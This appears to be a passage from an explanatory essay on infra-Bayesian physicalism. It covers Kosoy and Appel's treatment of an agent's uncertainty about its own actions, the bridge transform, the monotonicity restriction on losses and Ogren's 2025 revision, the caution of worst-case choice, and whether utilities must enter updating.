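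Ordinary probabilities also distort how the agent evaluates its options. In the theory, the agent minimizes its worst-case expected loss. To evaluate a policy, it keeps only the cases where its program follows that policy. If its credence in following the policy were 0.01, only 1% of the probability would remain. The theory treats the missing 99% as having no loss, so a policy would look good just because the agent was unlikely to follow it. Knightian uncertainty about its own behaviour avoids this, because the agent's set of measures then includes, for each policy, some that give it probability 1. This is close to Levi's view that a deliberating agent has no credences about its own options, although here the agent's beliefs cover its act and allow that act any probability from 0 to 1.

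The agent's losses depend on which computations the world runs and what they output. A selfish agent cares about the inputs on which the world runs its own program. An agent that wants paperclips has to specify a model of physics in which paperclips are well defined, and then value worlds that run computations from that model containing many paperclips. It would value perfectly simulated paperclips as much as metal ones. One can accept the theory of belief without accepting this view of value, but the agent's losses can refer to the world only through the computations the world runs.

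Oesterheld doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. The bridge transform partly answers this doubt by defining exactly which programs are running, but the definition is relative to a hypothesis. If the hypothesis $\Theta$ already settles a program's output, the world counts as running that program. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that this may make it subjective which programs are running, and leave the question open.

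### What a physicalist agent can value

The bridge transform can establish that the world runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a finer description of the world may always reveal more computations. For example, a description in terms of atoms may reveal computations that one in terms of tennis balls leaves out. Kosoy and Appel therefore require losses to be monotonic, meaning that running more computations can never increase the loss. Otherwise the agent, which prepares for the worst case, would assume that any program it dislikes is running, whatever it did.

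Suppose a selfish agent can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Its loss must be highest if it has neither experience and lowest if it has both, even if we would call the green room torture. Death is therefore the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and creating another copy of it can never be bad. For an agent that cares about others, no world can be worse than an empty one. Kosoy calls this the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework, and accepts that people seem to have preferences that violate it.

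Kosoy and Appel considered several responses. Perhaps an ideal physicalist would obey the restriction, and people are not ideal physicalists. Perhaps an agent that seems to prefer death to torture expects an afterlife, because it can't be certain that death is final. Or perhaps the mathematics needs changing. One easy change would be to use only the measures on which as few computations run as possible. But the agent's beliefs would then no longer fit together when it moved to a finer description, and they expected this to interfere with learning.

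In April 2025 Marcus Ogren published a revision of infra-Bayesian physicalism on LessWrong that removes the monotonicity restriction. Any such revision has to reject a step in the argument for the restriction, either that the agent can never rule out that a program is running or that it must prepare for the worst when it can't. If the revision succeeds, an agent can regard itself as part of the physical world and still want some computations not to happen. The restriction would then come from how Kosoy and Appel first combined belief with choice, not from physicalism itself.

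At least in the original version of infra-Bayesianism, the form of an agent's beliefs and its decision rule also limit the goals it can have. This is the reverse of wishful thinking, in which an agent's goals distort its picture of the world.

### Caution, complexity and alternatives

Many people will find worst-case choice too cautious. Suppose an agent's set allows any probability of rain from 0.1 to 0.9. It won't pay 20 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it rains, because the ticket's worst-case value is 10 cents. For the same reason, it won't pay 20 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it doesn't rain, although it would pay 40 cents for both tickets together. If the real chance of rain is one half, the agent gives up an average profit of 30 cents each time it refuses a single ticket at 20 cents.

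Kosoy and Appel reply that the worst case is only a guaranteed minimum, and that the agent will do better when no adversary is choosing its environment. The agent can also divide its credence among several smaller sets, which makes it less cautious. But someone has to choose the sizes of the sets. A set that is too small may leave out the truth, and one that is too large makes the agent refuse good bets.

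The theory is also hard to test on particular cases. Kosoy and Appel now advise newcomers not to start with the 2020 sequence, because its notation is obsolete and they didn't write it for teaching. In 2023 someone on LessWrong offered $500 for an explanation of the theory in game-theoretic terms. Gelb's sequence makes the basic theory easier to check, but much of physicalism remains untested. When Kosoy and Appel published physicalism, they called their definition of the agent's options tentative because only one result supported it, and they had not yet proved how well such an agent learns.

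Infra-Bayesianism shows that a precise theory can make updating depend on utilities, but not that every adequate theory must. In the example with A and B, the dependence comes from using a set of measures, choosing by the worst case and requiring the agent to keep to its plan. With a single prior, the value of the unobserved branch cancels. In this example, it also cancels if the agent averages the best and worst cases, as one version of the economist Leonid Hurwicz's rule recommends, because with two measures this is the same as using an even mixture of them.

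A designer could even remove utilities from the core and keep exactly the same choices as Kosoy and Appel's agent. The core would store A and B unchanged, along with the fact that the outcome was "win or lose". The decision system would then add the value of the unobserved branch and calculate the worst case. An embedded agent might not have room for the full measures, which describe everything that could have happened, whereas the update rule reduces the unobserved part of each measure to one number. That is a good practical reason to use utilities in updating, but it depends on how much the agent can store.

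Logical inductors can also deal with a truth that lies outside the agent's hypotheses, as Kosoy and Appel point out in their introduction, and their prices don't depend on anyone's goals. But logical inductors only make predictions, and an agent that acts on those predictions may still break its plans. Showing that utilities have to enter updating would require a proof that no predictor of this kind, combined with a separate decision system, could give an embedded agent equally good guarantees.
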